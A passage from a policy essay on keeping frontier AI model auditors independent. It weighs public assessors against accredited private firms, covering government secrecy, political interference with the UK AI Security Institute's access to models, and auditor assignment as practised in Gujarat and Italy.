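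A public body could remove an assessor's fear of not being invited back, and the Italian reform suggests that this alone can make auditors stricter. But a public body would bring its own problems, including secrecy, because a government can keep an assessor's findings from the public as easily as a company can. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier models. In September, advocacy groups complained in a letter published by ARI (2026) that the government had not released the framework, and objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to the models.

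Political interference can also undermine a reviewer's independence. TVN24 reports that in the autumn the Trump administration lifted a block on giving American models to the UK's AI Security Institute for early safety tests. The institute takes no orders from the developers, but a foreign government had still been able to cut off its access to their models. Governments also want their own AI companies to succeed, and may not welcome a finding that would delay one of them.

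*Frontier AI Auditing* argues for private auditors under public supervision, partly out of doubt that governments alone have enough expertise or can move fast enough. The supervising body it proposes could punish bad work by revoking accreditation, but a developer could still pick the most lenient accredited firm. Once there are enough qualified firms, the supervising body could prevent this by assigning auditors itself, as in Gujarat and Italy.
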